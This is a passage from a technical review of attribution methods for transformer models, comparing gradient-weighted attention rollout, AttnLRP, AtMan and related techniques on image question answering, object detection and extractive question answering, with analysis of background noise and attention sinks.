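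In Google's language model Flan-T5, for example, the encoder reads a question and a passage, and the decoder writes the answer. To explain one answer token, we use its logit as the target score and read the row for the decoder position that produced it, which contains a score for every token of the question and passage. Each additional answer token needs its own backward pass and row.

### Questions about images

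Chefer and colleagues tested the rules on two models that answer questions about photographs. VisualBERT joins the text and image tokens into one sequence and uses only self-attention, so the self-attention rule and one square relevance matrix are enough. LXMERT processes the question and 36 image regions separately and connects them through cross-attention. Its CLS token belongs to the text, so the CLS row of Rᵗⁱ gives the relevance of each image region, and the CLS row of Rᵗᵗ gives the relevance of each question token.

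The tests used 10,000 random examples from the validation set of VQA, a collection of questions about images. Each test removed tokens from either the image or the question and left the other intact. The score is the area under the model's accuracy curve. As on ImageNet, lower is better in the positive test and higher is better in the negative test. Accuracy never falls to zero, even when the whole image or question is removed, because the model can still guess from what remains.

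For VisualBERT, the results were:

| Method | Image, positive | Image, negative | Text, positive | Text, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 58.41 | 67.44 | 40.77 | 40.93 |
| Raw attention | 50.85 | 67.68 | 36.52 | 46.99 |
| Grad-CAM | 63.00 | 65.89 | 41.45 | 44.31 |
| Partial LRP (last attention layer) | 51.22 | 67.42 | 36.85 | 46.51 |
| December 2020 method, with LRP | 49.39 | 68.19 | 33.91 | 49.68 |
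| March 2021 method | 49.90 | 68.40 | 31.66 | 52.79 |

The last two rows differ only in the use of LRP. Dropping LRP improved the results on text by 2.25 points in the positive test and 3.11 in the negative test. On images it made little difference, and the older method, which uses LRP, was half a point better in the positive test. The paper's claim that the new method outperforms all others on VisualBERT is therefore slightly too strong.

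For LXMERT, the supplement to Chefer and colleagues adds a version that uses the new cross-attention rules but keeps LRP:

| Method | Image, positive | Image, negative | Text, positive | Text, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 57.23 | 58.64 | 39.29 | 32.05 |
| Raw attention | 54.17 | 61.34 | 32.56 | 38.32 |
| Grad-CAM | 59.21 | 60.08 | 34.14 | 37.99 |
| Partial LRP (last attention layer) | 52.82 | 60.90 | 24.22 | 45.15 |
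| December 2020 method, with LRP | 52.75 | 61.46 | 21.68 | 48.24 |
| New rules, with LRP | 51.10 | 62.41 | 21.68 | 48.25 |
| New rules, without LRP | 51.10 | 63.24 | 21.61 | 48.70 |

The extra row separates the effects of the two changes. On images, the new rules alone improve on the December 2020 method by 1.65 points in the positive test and 0.95 in the negative test. Dropping LRP adds another 0.83 points in the negative test and nothing in the positive test. On text, neither change has much effect, which makes sense because the CLS row of Rᵗᵗ depends mainly on self-attention.

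These gains on images are real but modest. With 10,000 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about half a point, though the differences between methods should be more reliable than that, because all were tested on the same questions. The older method had no rule for cross-attention, so Chefer and colleagues adapted it by using only the last cross-attention map. Part of the improvement may therefore come from using all the cross-attention layers rather than from the exact rule for combining them.

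Rollout does worse than raw attention in all eight comparisons, although it did better on ViT-Base. This fits Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's later results on text classification.

### Object detection with DETR

DETR finds objects in photographs. Its encoder processes image features, and its decoder has tokens called queries, each of which can predict one object's class and a box around it. Row j of Rᵈᵉ is a heatmap for the object that query j detected.

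Chefer and colleagues turned these heatmaps into object outlines for the 5,000 validation images of MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with annotated objects. They kept queries with a class probability above 50% and separated object from background with Otsu's method, which picks a cut-off automatically. DETR had learned to predict boxes but not outlines. Average precision rises with outlines that match annotated objects and falls with false ones, while average recall measures how many annotated objects have a match.

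| Method | Average precision | Medium objects | Large objects | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Raw attention | 5.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Partial LRP | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| December 2020 method | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| March 2021 method | 13.1 | 14.4 | 24.6 | 19.3 |

The new method has its largest lead here, with almost twice the average precision of the next best method. Rollout fails almost completely, possibly because the rows of the encoder's rollout matrix converge. If every row is nearly the same, every detected object gets nearly the same heatmap, wherever it is in the photograph.

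The absolute scores are low, even under lenient conditions. Chefer and colleagues lowered the minimum IoU for a match from the usual 0.5 to 0.2 and left out results for small objects. They report that under a stricter threshold the other methods did only slightly better than chance, while their own did two to three times better than chance. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan reviewed research on multimodal models in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) and found that the evaluation of explanations was largely unsystematic, so scores from adjusted tests like this one are hard to compare across papers.

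The test also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. A detector could place a box correctly using only an object's edges, and a faithful heatmap would then cover a small part of the outline and score badly. Chefer and colleagues report no removal test for DETR and didn't test the encoder-decoder rules on a model that generates text.

### Which choices are heuristic

The stacked square matrix is a useful standard for judging the rules. If M fills the block where text rows meet image columns and the identity stands for the residual connection, ordinary matrix multiplication gives

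Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + M Rⁱⁱ
Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + M Rⁱᵗ

It also gives both of Chefer and colleagues' self-attention rules exactly. Their cross-attention rule for Rᵗⁱ differs from it by normalising and by multiplying from the left by (R̄ᵗᵗ)ᵀ.

Normalisation discards the size of the encoder's effects. Dividing every value in the encoder's remainder by 1,000 would leave R̄ᵉᵉ unchanged, even if the small values were correct and mixing between tokens in the encoder hardly mattered. If a row of the remainder contains only zeros, the formula divides zero by zero, so an implementation must handle that case separately.

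The fixed weight for each token's own content is also an assumption. Normalisation always assigns that content at least 50%, but measurements of it differ widely. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) estimated that 41% of the final encoder vector comes from the token at the same position in one translation model, and 47% in another. They contrasted this with the average of about 10% that Brunner and colleagues found in a different encoder.

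Chefer and colleagues tested some of these choices by removing them:

| Version | DETR, average precision | LXMERT image, positive | LXMERT image, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rules | 13.1 | 51.10 | 63.24 |
| No normalisation | 11.7 | 50.60 | 62.49 |
| Cross-attention rule reduced to adding M | 11.5 | 50.57 | 62.18 |
| Each update replaces the old matrix | 0.1 | 60.40 | 60.41 |

Adding each update to the previous matrix is essential. The other choices help on DETR, but on LXMERT removing them improves the positive test by about half a point and worsens the negative test by up to a point. Chefer and colleagues suggest that self-attention adds little on LXMERT because it has only 36 regions and the highest-scored one usually stays the same. On DETR, even the reduced rule scores well above the 7.2 of the December 2020 method, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the formula's more elaborate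 parts.

Huang and colleagues object to a different simplification in the 2021 rules, which add old and new relevance without weighting them by importance. Their method computes these weights from the token vectors and their gradients. In removal tests on questions about images, they report better results than the 2021 rules when removing text, but when removing image content they claim an advantage only over rollout.

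The scores in Rᵈᵉ and Rᵈᵈ also lack a common total. Because only the updates to Rᵈᵉ involve normalised matrices, the two can't be compared to estimate what share of a prediction came from the source. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) can estimate this share for translation models, because it applies LRP so that the relevance of the source sentence and of the words already written always adds up to 1.

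The left factor, (R̄ᵈᵈ)ᵀ in a decoder, is the hardest part to justify. Chefer and colleagues explain it as accounting for earlier mixing among the decoder's tokens, but the transpose reverses the direction of that mixing. Suppose a text decoder has two positions, and R̄ᵈᵈ has the rows (2, 0) and (0.4, 1.6). The entry is zero because position 1 can't attend to position 2. The transpose has the rows (2, 0.4) and (0, 1.6), so position 1 receives 0.4 times whatever position 2 drew from the encoder, even though the model can't pass information from position 2 to position 1. Ferrando and colleagues avoid this in their encoder-decoder version of rollout by multiplying the cross-attention matrix only by the encoder's matrix, on the right.

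No ablation removes the left factor alone, so its effect on the scores is unknown. If the decoder starts from a single position, R̄ᵈᵈ is 2 for the first token of an answer, so the factor doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. For later answer tokens, self-attention in the next decoder layer can pass the misplaced relevance to the row used as the explanation.

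## The test on extractive question answering, 2023–2024

In extractive question answering, a model answers a question by copying text from a given passage. Chefer and colleagues left this task out of their text experiments in 2020 and tested no text generators in 2021. Three studies from 2023 and early 2024 used the task to compare attribution methods, and two of them included a gradient-weighted method.

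All three used a version of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which each answer is a marked span of a short passage. *ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) reports 107,785 questions in the 2016 version. Its passages average 152.7 tokens and its answers 3.4, so an answer makes up about 2% of its passage. SQuAD v2 adds questions that the passage doesn't answer.

### The marked answer as a reference

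In extractive question answering, the model copies its answer from the passage, normally from one known place, so researchers know in advance where a good heatmap should peak. They don't know this for sentiment classification, where a prediction can depend on words anywhere in a review. The copied answer is also so short that a method is unlikely to highlight it by luck. The dataset already contains the answer positions, so researchers don't have to pay annotators to mark them.

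But the model needs words other than the answer to find it. One example in the AttnLRP study by Achtibat and colleagues pairs a passage about the Normans with the question "In what country is Normandy located?", and the marked answer is "France". If a model finds the answer by matching "Normandy" in the question with "Normandy" in the passage, a faithful map would highlight both occurrences. A large language model may also be able to answer without the passage, in which case "France" in the text may have contributed little.

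Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the model relies only on the marked answer. They say this assumption is not entirely accurate but is good enough to identify a trend.

### AtMan and the share of score on the answer

Deiseroth and colleagues introduced AtMan, a method that weakens attention to one token at a time. In every layer and head, it multiplies the scores for attention to that token by 0.1 before the softmax. It then measures how much the cross-entropy of the answer rises. A higher cross-entropy means the model considers the answer less likely. In their example, a model completes "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with "fries". The cross-entropy of "fries" is 1.72 before any attention is weakened, and "burgers" is the most influential token, with a score of 14.2.

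AtMan needs one forward pass per token, but no backward pass and hardly any extra memory. Multiplying a token's attention score by 0.1 weakens attention to that token when the score is positive, but strengthens it when the score is negative, because a score of −3, for example, rises to −0.3.

Deiseroth and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion parameters. For attributions xᵢ, and labels yᵢ that are 1 in the answer and 0 elsewhere, they computed

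precision = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ

recall = Σ (xᵢ / max x) yᵢ / Σ yᵢ

and averaged both over all questions. They call the averages mAP and mAR, although these differ from the usual average precision, which depends on a ranking. Precision here is the share of the total score that falls on the answer. Recall is the average score of the answer tokens, relative to the highest score anywhere. A map that gives every token the same score has a recall of 100% but a precision of only about 2%, so high recall alone means little.

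| Method | Precision on SQuAD (mAP, %) |
|---|---|
| Rollout | 23.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.5 |
| Input × gradient | 51.7 |
| Gradient-weighted method of Chefer and colleagues | 72.7 |
| AtMan | 73.7 |

Rollout's recall was 53.4%, compared with 93.4% for AtMan. Its precision was poor, but still about ten times what an even spread would give. This may be partly because Deiseroth and colleagues, in adapting rollout to a decoder, appended the answer to the prompt and read the attention only from the answer's positions. The answer's tokens could then attend to the same words in the passage, which would help rollout find them.

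The gradient-weighted method scored within one point of AtMan on precision and slightly higher on recall. Deiseroth and colleagues cite the December 2020 paper for this method, so they may have tested the version with LRP. Their claim that AtMan thoroughly outperforms all earlier methods is fair for the other baselines but not for this one. However, the gap widens to 4.3 points (77.5 against 81.8) in the interquartile mean, which excludes the best and worst quarters of the results.

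On average, almost three quarters of the gradient-weighted score was on the answer. This test showed little sign of the serious background noise that Achtibat and colleagues later reported.

### Precision@20

In *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (January 2024), Song, Cui and colleagues tested smaller models, BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which select an answer by predicting where it starts and ends. They explained both predictions. Their method modifies the December 2020 version of gradient-weighted rollout by keeping LRP relevance only from selected heads. They compared it with other methods, including AttCAT, which combines attention weights with input gradients.

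The results, as Precision@20 in per cent, were:

| SQuAD version and model | Rollout | Raw attention, last layer | AttCAT | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, BERT | 4.62 | 36.33 | 31.44 | 52.97 |
| v1, GPT-2 | 5.86 | 28.97 | 17.53 | 51.62 |
| v1, RoBERTa | 8.04 | 45.61 | 47.32 | 67.31 |
| v2, BERT | 6.15 | 4.69 | 18.81 | 27.03 |
| v2, GPT-2 | 5.54 | 27.85 | 16.99 | 49.63 |
| v2, RoBERTa | 5.87 | 18.09 | 23.39 | 56.41 |

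Song and colleagues give no formula for Precision@20, which usually means the share of the 20 highest-scored tokens that are correct. The answers average 3.4 tokens, so that share could average at most 17%, and a score of 67.31 must come from a different calculation. It could be the share of answer tokens that appear among the top 20. In that case, a random ranking of a 153-token passage would score about 13%, and rollout would be worse than chance on every model.

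Rollout has the lowest score in five of the six rows, whatever the formula. Scores on the two dataset versions are harder to compare because the models also differ. Song and colleagues used separately fine-tuned BERT models for v1 and v2, which may partly explain why raw attention's score fell from 36.33 to 4.69. They found no GPT-2 model trained on v2, so they used the v1 model for both versions, and its scores barely changed.

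The comparison doesn't include gradient-weighted rollout, which they tested only on classification with BERT. On all five classification datasets, masking the tokens that gradient-weighted rollout ranked highest reduced the model's confidence more than masking the tokens that rollout ranked highest. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, and Azarkhalili and Libbrecht later found a similar result.

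### How AttnLRP works

The paper that introduced AttnLRP gives the most detailed comparison on question answering. AttnLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation to the whole transformer. The difficult operation in attention is multiplying the weights by the values, because both contribute to the result.

AttnLRP divides the relevance of each such product equally between the attention weight and the value, which keeps the total the same. For example, an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 contribute 2 to the output. If this contribution has a relevance of 2, the weight and the value each receive 1. The value's relevance passes back to the token that supplied the value. The weight's relevance passes back through the softmax to the query and key that determined the weight, and a constant term absorbs part of it. Normalisation steps pass relevance back unchanged. In language models, AttnLRP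 applies the usual LRP rule to the linear layers, including those in the feed-forward networks.

AttnLRP passes a single score back through the model, whereas gradient-weighted rollout multiplies attention maps across layers. AttnLRP also keeps negative contributions, so a token can count as evidence against the answer.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested CP-LRP, a 2022 method that treats attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. It can't attribute relevance to the queries and keys, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one token and not another.

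### Models, questions and settings

Achtibat and colleagues tested the language models Flan-T5-XL and Mixtral 8x7b on SQuAD v2. Flan-T5-XL is an encoder-decoder model. Mixtral is a decoder with several feed-forward networks in each layer and a router that selects among them for each token. The prompts contained the passage and the question, and Mixtral's also included an instruction to use few words. The inputs ranged from 169 to 4,060 tokens.

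The test included only questions that the model answered correctly. This makes the marked answer a more reasonable reference, because a wrong answer would usually have come from elsewhere in the passage. But the results don't apply to errors, where a user would probably most want an explanation.

Flan-T5 usually gives the answer directly, so they explained only the first answer token. For this token, the questionable left factor in the 2021 cross-attention rules has no effect on the ranking. Mixtral writes full sentences, so they located the answer within the sentence, computed a map for each answer token and added the maps.

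They note that gradient-based methods can use a single backward pass instead of a separate one for each answer token. This doesn't change the result for input times gradient, because the gradients add up, but it can change the map for gradient-weighted rollout. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 has a gradient of 2 for one answer token and −2 for another. The separate maps have values of 1 and 0, because negative products are set to zero, and their sum is 1. In a joint pass, the gradients cancel and the value is 0. If the experiment used joint passes, the Mixtral scores are for a slightly different method from summing separate maps.

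The discard threshold had little effect on the language models' heatmaps for rollout with or without gradients, so Achtibat and colleagues discarded no weights. Their formula removes the strongest weights, so this result is not evidence against using filtering to reduce background noise. Removing many weak weights is a more promising way to clear a background of small scores.

### Top-1 accuracy and overlap

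On SQuAD v2, the methods scored as follows:

| Method | Mixtral, top-1 | Mixtral, IoU | Flan-T5, top-1 | Flan-T5, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Rollout | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Input × gradient | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| AtMan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
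| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Plain rollout does no better than random scores on either Mixtral or Flan-T5. On Mixtral, this may be because rollout drifts towards the first token in decoders. That doesn't explain the Flan-T5 result, because Flan-T5's encoder has no causal mask.

Adding gradients to attention rollout raises top-1 accuracy, the share of questions for which the peak falls inside the answer, from 0.05 to 0.91 on Mixtral and from 0.02 to 0.94 on Flan-T5. AttnLRP scores 0.96 on Mixtral and 0.94 on Flan-T5. Gradient-weighted rollout works well on both models for a user who only wants to know which word the answer came from.

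Gradient-weighted rollout does much worse on overlap with the answer, measured by intersection over union (IoU). AtMan finds the answer less often, but its IoU on Mixtral is about twice as high (0.83 against 0.40) and also higher than AttnLRP's. On Flan-T5, CP-LRP has slightly lower top-1 accuracy than gradient-weighted rollout (0.91 against 0.94) but a far higher IoU (0.83 against 0.53).

Grad-CAM is the most informative comparison because in this study it weights only the last attention map by its gradient, while gradient-weighted rollout does something similar in every layer and multiplies the results. Gradient-weighted rollout's top-1 accuracy is higher than Grad-CAM's by 9 points on Mixtral and 13 on Flan-T5, but its IoU is lower by 0.32 and 0.17, respectively. Including the earlier layers therefore seems to help the method find the answer but also to raise the scores of tokens outside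 it.

AttnLRP's results on Mixtral depend heavily on the parts of the model outside attention. Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP and replaced its rules one group at a time:

| Rules for Mixtral | Top-1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| AttnLRP rules for attention | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Also for the multiplications in feed-forward networks | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Also for the routers | 0.96 | 0.72 |

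Gradient-weighted rollout reaches 0.91 without special rules for any of these parts, because the gradients already pass through them.

### A correct peak with poor overlap

An invented example shows how the two measures can differ so much. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, and the three answer tokens score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 while the other 97 score 0.02 each. The peak is in the answer, and even the weakest answer token scores 35 times as much as any token outside the answer. In a heatmap, the background would be almost invisible.

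The answer's scores add up to 2.5 and the background's to 1.94, so the answer has 56% of the total. If every token with a positive score counts as highlighted, all 100 tokens are highlighted and the IoU is 3/100, or 0.03. A map that gave all 100 tokens the same positive score would have the same IoU.

Longer passages make the result worse, even if the individual scores stay the same:

| Tokens in the passage | Share of score on the answer | IoU, all positive tokens | IoU, tokens above half the maximum |
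|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 11% | 0.003 | 1.00 |
| 4,060 | 3% | 0.0007 | 1.00 |

"Background noise" can therefore mean a few strong scores in the wrong places, which would mislead a reader, or thousands of tiny ones, which a modest cut-off would remove. A single IoU value isn't enough to tell which kind is present.

This may also help explain why the studies' results differ. Deiseroth and colleagues weighted each token by its score, so small background scores lowered the gradient-weighted method's result only slightly, and it came close to AtMan. In the AttnLRP study, its IoU on Mixtral was about half of AtMan's. But the model, the passages and possibly the version of the method also changed, so the measure may not explain the whole difference.

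### What the published IoU can mean

Achtibat and colleagues describe their IoU only as the overlap between the positive attribution values and the marked answer, without giving a formula or cut-off. The published figures don't fit a simple count of positive tokens. Plain rollout gives every token of the passage a positive score, so counting would make its IoU equal to the answer's share of the tokens. That share is about 0.03, judging by the random top-1 accuracy, but the table lists 0.10 and 0.08 for plain rollout.

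A higher cut-off wouldn't explain the random row either. If the answer makes up 3% of the tokens, a random selection of m tokens contains 0.03m answer tokens on average. The selection and the answer together include at least m tokens, so the expected IoU is at most 0.03m/m, or 0.03, but the reported values are 0.09 and 0.08. Perhaps the calculation weights tokens by their scores, or the two measures use different markings of the answer. So an IoU of 0.40 can't be converted into a number of wrongly highlighted tokens, although it can still be compared with the other values in its column.

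Counting only positive attributions also favours methods that can assign negative ones. In the 100-token example, suppose 48 of the background scores were −0.02 instead of 0.02. The background's total magnitude would be unchanged, but the answer's share of the positive score would rise from 56% to 72%. AttnLRP can benefit from this, while gradient-weighted rollout can't, because all its attributions are zero or higher. The advantage is probably too small to explain the whole gap, since Grad-CAM and AtMan also score well, and input times gradient scores poorly even though its attributions can be negative.

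Flan-T5 has a further mismatch between the explanation and the reference. For a question about how much dust blows out of the Sahara each year, the answer is "182 million", and the model's first answer token is "18". A perfect explanation of that token might highlight only "18" in the passage, which would reduce its overlap with the marked answer if that answer includes the rest of "182 million".

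### Noise or evidence

The published heatmaps suggest that the formula isn't the only cause of the low overlap. Achtibat and colleagues show one example for Flan-T5 and two for Mixtral, and report background noise for gradient-weighted rollout in all three. The other methods also have failures. When Mixtral answers "Ibn Sina" to a question about early geology, Grad-CAM highlights all of the name except its first token, and AtMan also misses part of it. For the Normandy question, CP-LRP gives "Normandy" its highest score. The top-1 test counts this as an error, although the model could hardly answer the question without that word.

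In the Sahara example, AttnLRP also assigns scores outside the answer. It gives "18" the highest score but gives positive and negative relevance to "27.7", "132" and "average". Achtibat and colleagues conjecture that this contrast reflects the reasoning of the model, which has to distinguish the dust that leaves the Sahara from the dust that stays on the ground.

The same argument could apply to some of what they call noise in gradient-weighted rollout. A token outside the answer may have helped the model find the answer. We can't tell from the SQuAD comparison because it includes no removal test. Such a test would remove the highlighted tokens outside the answer, leave the answer in place, and measure how far the answer's logit falls. If the logit hardly changed, it would be right to call those tokens noise.

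### Removal tests in the same study

Achtibat and colleagues did run removal tests on other tasks, and they report the area between the two removal curves, measured in logits. The tests covered 3,200 ImageNet photographs with ViT-Base and 4,000 texts with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a decoder from Meta. On IMDB, Llama 2 classified film reviews, and on Wikipedia it predicted the next word after up to 512 tokens. Higher scores are better:

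| Method | ImageNet | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | −0.82 | 2.01 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The standard errors are at most 0.15, so most of these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Rollout's negative scores on text mean that the tokens it ranked lowest mattered more to the prediction than those it ranked highest.

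Gradient-weighted rollout does much better here than AtMan and Grad-CAM, although both had a far higher IoU on SQuAD. On Wikipedia, its score is almost three times AtMan's. This is good evidence against judging the method's faithfulness by its overlap with marked answers. The models and tasks differ, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. AtMan and Grad-CAM may work better when the evidence is concentrated in a few tokens, as Achtibat and colleagues' remarks on structured and unstructured tasks suggest.

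The Wikipedia score combines two averages. When only the top-ranked tokens remained in the input, the average logit was 8.79 for gradient-weighted rollout and 9.08 for AttnLRP. When those tokens were removed, the averages were −1.00 and −1.85, where lower is better. Most of AttnLRP's lead therefore comes from the second average. The tokens that gradient-weighted rollout ranks high support the prediction almost as well as AttnLRP's, but those it ranks low contain more useful evidence than AttnLRP's.

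AttnLRP's large lead on ImageNet depends on an extra rule that reduces the influence of opposing contributions. Achtibat and colleagues tuned this rule for vision transformers. With the standard LRP rule in all linear and convolutional layers, AttnLRP scored 2.79, barely more than gradient-weighted rollout's 2.60. The text results don't depend on the extra rule, so they are better evidence for AttnLRP.

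All these comparisons come from researchers who were proposing their own method. Deiseroth and colleagues proposed AtMan, Song and colleagues a selection of heads, and Achtibat and colleagues AttnLRP. Achtibat and colleagues did tune several competing methods, and they published results where AttnLRP scored lower than another method, such as AtMan's higher IoU on Mixtral. But they had to adapt AtMan to encoder-decoder models themselves, and for SQuAD they report neither the number of questions nor standard errors. A small gap, such as 0.96 against 0.91 in top-1 accuracy, is therefore less certain than the gap between 0.72 and 0.40 in IoU.

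## Where the background noise comes from

Achtibat and colleagues attribute the poor overlap between gradient-weighted rollout and the marked answers on SQuAD to background noise, but they don't trace the noise to any step of the method. Possible sources are the removal of negative products, the multiplication across layers, tokens that attract attention regardless of their content and, for images, the coarse grid of patches. Some of the background may also be correct, because a model has to use words outside the answer to find the answer.

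### Zeroing before averaging

Suppose a token has no bearing on the answer, and its products of attention and gradient in a layer's 32 heads are independent noise, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Positive and negative values mostly cancel when averaged over the heads, so the average has a standard deviation of s/√32, or about 0.18s.

The March 2021 formula of Chefer and colleagues sets the negative values to zero first, which leaves nothing to cancel the positive ones. The mean of what remains is

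s/√(2π) ≈ 0.40s

Averaging over more heads brings the scores of irrelevant tokens closer together but doesn't lower this mean. Their standard deviation is 0.10s, so nearly all of them score between 0.2s and 0.6s. Gildenblat's version averages first and then sets negative values to zero, so half of the irrelevant tokens score exactly zero.

Now add three answer tokens to a passage of 100 tokens, and let each have a product of about 20s in one head and noise in the other 31:

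| | Zeroing before averaging | Averaging before zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of an irrelevant token | 0.40s | 0.07s |
| Mean score of an answer token | 1.01s | 0.63s |
| Answer's share of the total score | 7% | 22% |
| Answer's lead over the background, in standard deviations | 5.9 | 3.5 |

Zeroing first greatly reduces the answer's share of the score, but makes the answer easier to pick out because the background becomes more even. This is consistent with the SQuAD results, where the peaks are correct but the overlap is poor.

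This is a calculation, not a measurement, and it depends on its assumptions. If all heads gave a token the same value, the order of the two steps wouldn't matter. If the evidence for the answer were spread evenly over the 32 heads, the lead would be about the same either way (3.8 against 3.5). Achtibat and colleagues don't report how much the products vary between heads.

The nearest measurement comes from images. LeGrad, the method of Bousselham, uses the gradients of the attention weights without multiplying them by the weights, and it also sets negative values to zero. Bousselham varied how much of each negative gradient the method kept, and repeated the masking tests on a large Vision Transformer:

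| Share of negative gradients kept | Negative test (higher is better) | Positive test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.48 | 15.23 |
| 10% | 54.33 | 15.39 |
| 50% | 53.25 | 15.84 |
| 70% | 52.96 | 16.33 |
| 100% | 52.01 | 16.80 |

Zeroing the negative gradients on a still larger model improved the negative test from 60.28 to 61.72 and left the positive test at 18.26. These results suggest that the zeroing step isn't simply a mistake, but they don't rule out a positive minimum score for every token, because a masking test uses only the order of the scores, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the order.

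### Multiplying the floor

A small floor in each layer can grow when the layers are multiplied. Suppose each row of every layer's weighted map has a floor with a total weight of 0.1, spread evenly over all tokens, and the row being explained draws on the answer once, in the first layer, with a weight of 1. If the maps of L layers were added, the background would total 0.1L. In the product of the matrices I + M, it totals 1.1ᴸ − 1, because each layer's floor also passes on the floors of the layers below.

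| Layers | Background, maps added | Answer's share | Background, matrices multiplied | Answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 63% | 0.77 | 56% |
| 12 | 1.2 | 45% | 2.14 | 32% |
| 32 | 3.2 | 24% | 20.1 | 5% |

How much it matters whether layers are added or multiplied depends on the size of the floor. With a total weight of 0.01 per layer, 32 layers give a background of 0.32 when added and 0.37 when multiplied, which is a small difference. The floor scales with the gradients, so larger logits would also worsen the background.

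The published evidence on depth is indirect. Grad-CAM's higher IoU on SQuAD suggests that the earlier layers add background noise, but Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout may differ in more than the number of layers. In the attention version of Grad-CAM that Bousselham describes, each head has a single weight, the average of all its gradients, and much of the noise would cancel in that average. If Achtibat and colleagues used the same version, the averaging could explain the gap in IoU as easily as the number of layers could. Running gradient-weighted rollout on the last layer alone would separate the two explanations.

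### Attention sinks

Some tokens receive a lot of attention that has little to do with their content. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) describes an attention sink as a persistent concentration of attention on early positions, often the first, whatever the text means. According to a common explanation, summarised in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), softmax makes each row of attention weights add up to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is a good match, and every later position can attend to the early tokens.

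The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also covers competing explanations based on outlier values in the network, a built-in attention bias, and the sink's role as a fixed reference point for the other vectors. In GPT-2, the sink depends on a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward network's treatment of position, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these components weakens, removes or moves the sink. Other models lack one or another of them and still have sinks, so there is probably no single mechanism.

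Image models have something similar. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that the artefacts in the attention maps of DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 coincide with patches whose vectors are unusually long. These patches tend to lie in uniform areas such as a plain background. According to a summary in *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), their vectors contain less information about the patch itself than other patches' vectors do, and more about the whole image.

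Training the models with registers, extra tokens that belong to no part of the image, made their attention maps much cleaner. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) proposes removing the high-norm patches without retraining, by editing the neurons that create them. How common these patches are depends partly on how they are defined. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% of vectors in each model as outliers, so every model has some by definition.

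Suppose every token of a 197-token image puts half of its attention on one background patch, the sink, in every layer and spreads the rest evenly. After 12 layers of plain rollout, nearly every row of the rollout matrix gives the sink 50% and each other token about 0.26%, so the heatmap has one bright spot in an empty part of the picture. *ASAP* (2026), a method for discarding unneeded image patches, relies on this behaviour. It treats the rollout product as a Markov chain in which the sink accumulates weight, and uses each patch's distance from the sink to judge how much the patch matters.

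Gradient weighting should reduce the problem. Bousselham reports that register tokens receive high attention but have gradients close to zero, so raising the attention on them hardly changes the score. But Bousselham also finds that maps from the March 2021 method show artefacts like those of raw attention, with a few intense spots in the background. In one example, the map meant to explain a basket barely highlights it.

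The two observations can both be true, because the method multiplies the gradient by the attention weight. A sink with a weight of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.006, while a useful patch with a weight of 0.002 and a gradient of 1 scores 0.002. High-norm patches may also have larger gradients than registers, since they hold information about the whole image that the classifier could use. In that case the information would affect the prediction, but the heatmap would show it in the wrong place.

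Sinks are a less likely cause of the low overlap on SQuAD. Gradient-weighted rollout usually peaks inside the answer, so the first token of the text can't often have the highest score, unless the test for the peak excluded that token. A single high-scoring token would also barely change an overlap measure that counts tokens, although it could matter if the measure weights tokens by score.

Other methods have more visible trouble with the start of the text. When Achtibat and colleagues used CP-LRP to explain how Llama 2 completed a sentence about the 1922 Everest expedition, the method assigned strong relevance to the start-of-sequence token.

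A causal test of sinks also needs careful interpretation. *Sink-Aware Pruning* notes that removing them can severely harm models that generate text from left to right. The first token would then score as highly important in a removal test. That score would correctly describe the computation, but it wouldn't explain why the model chose one answer over another.

### Checkerboards in image maps

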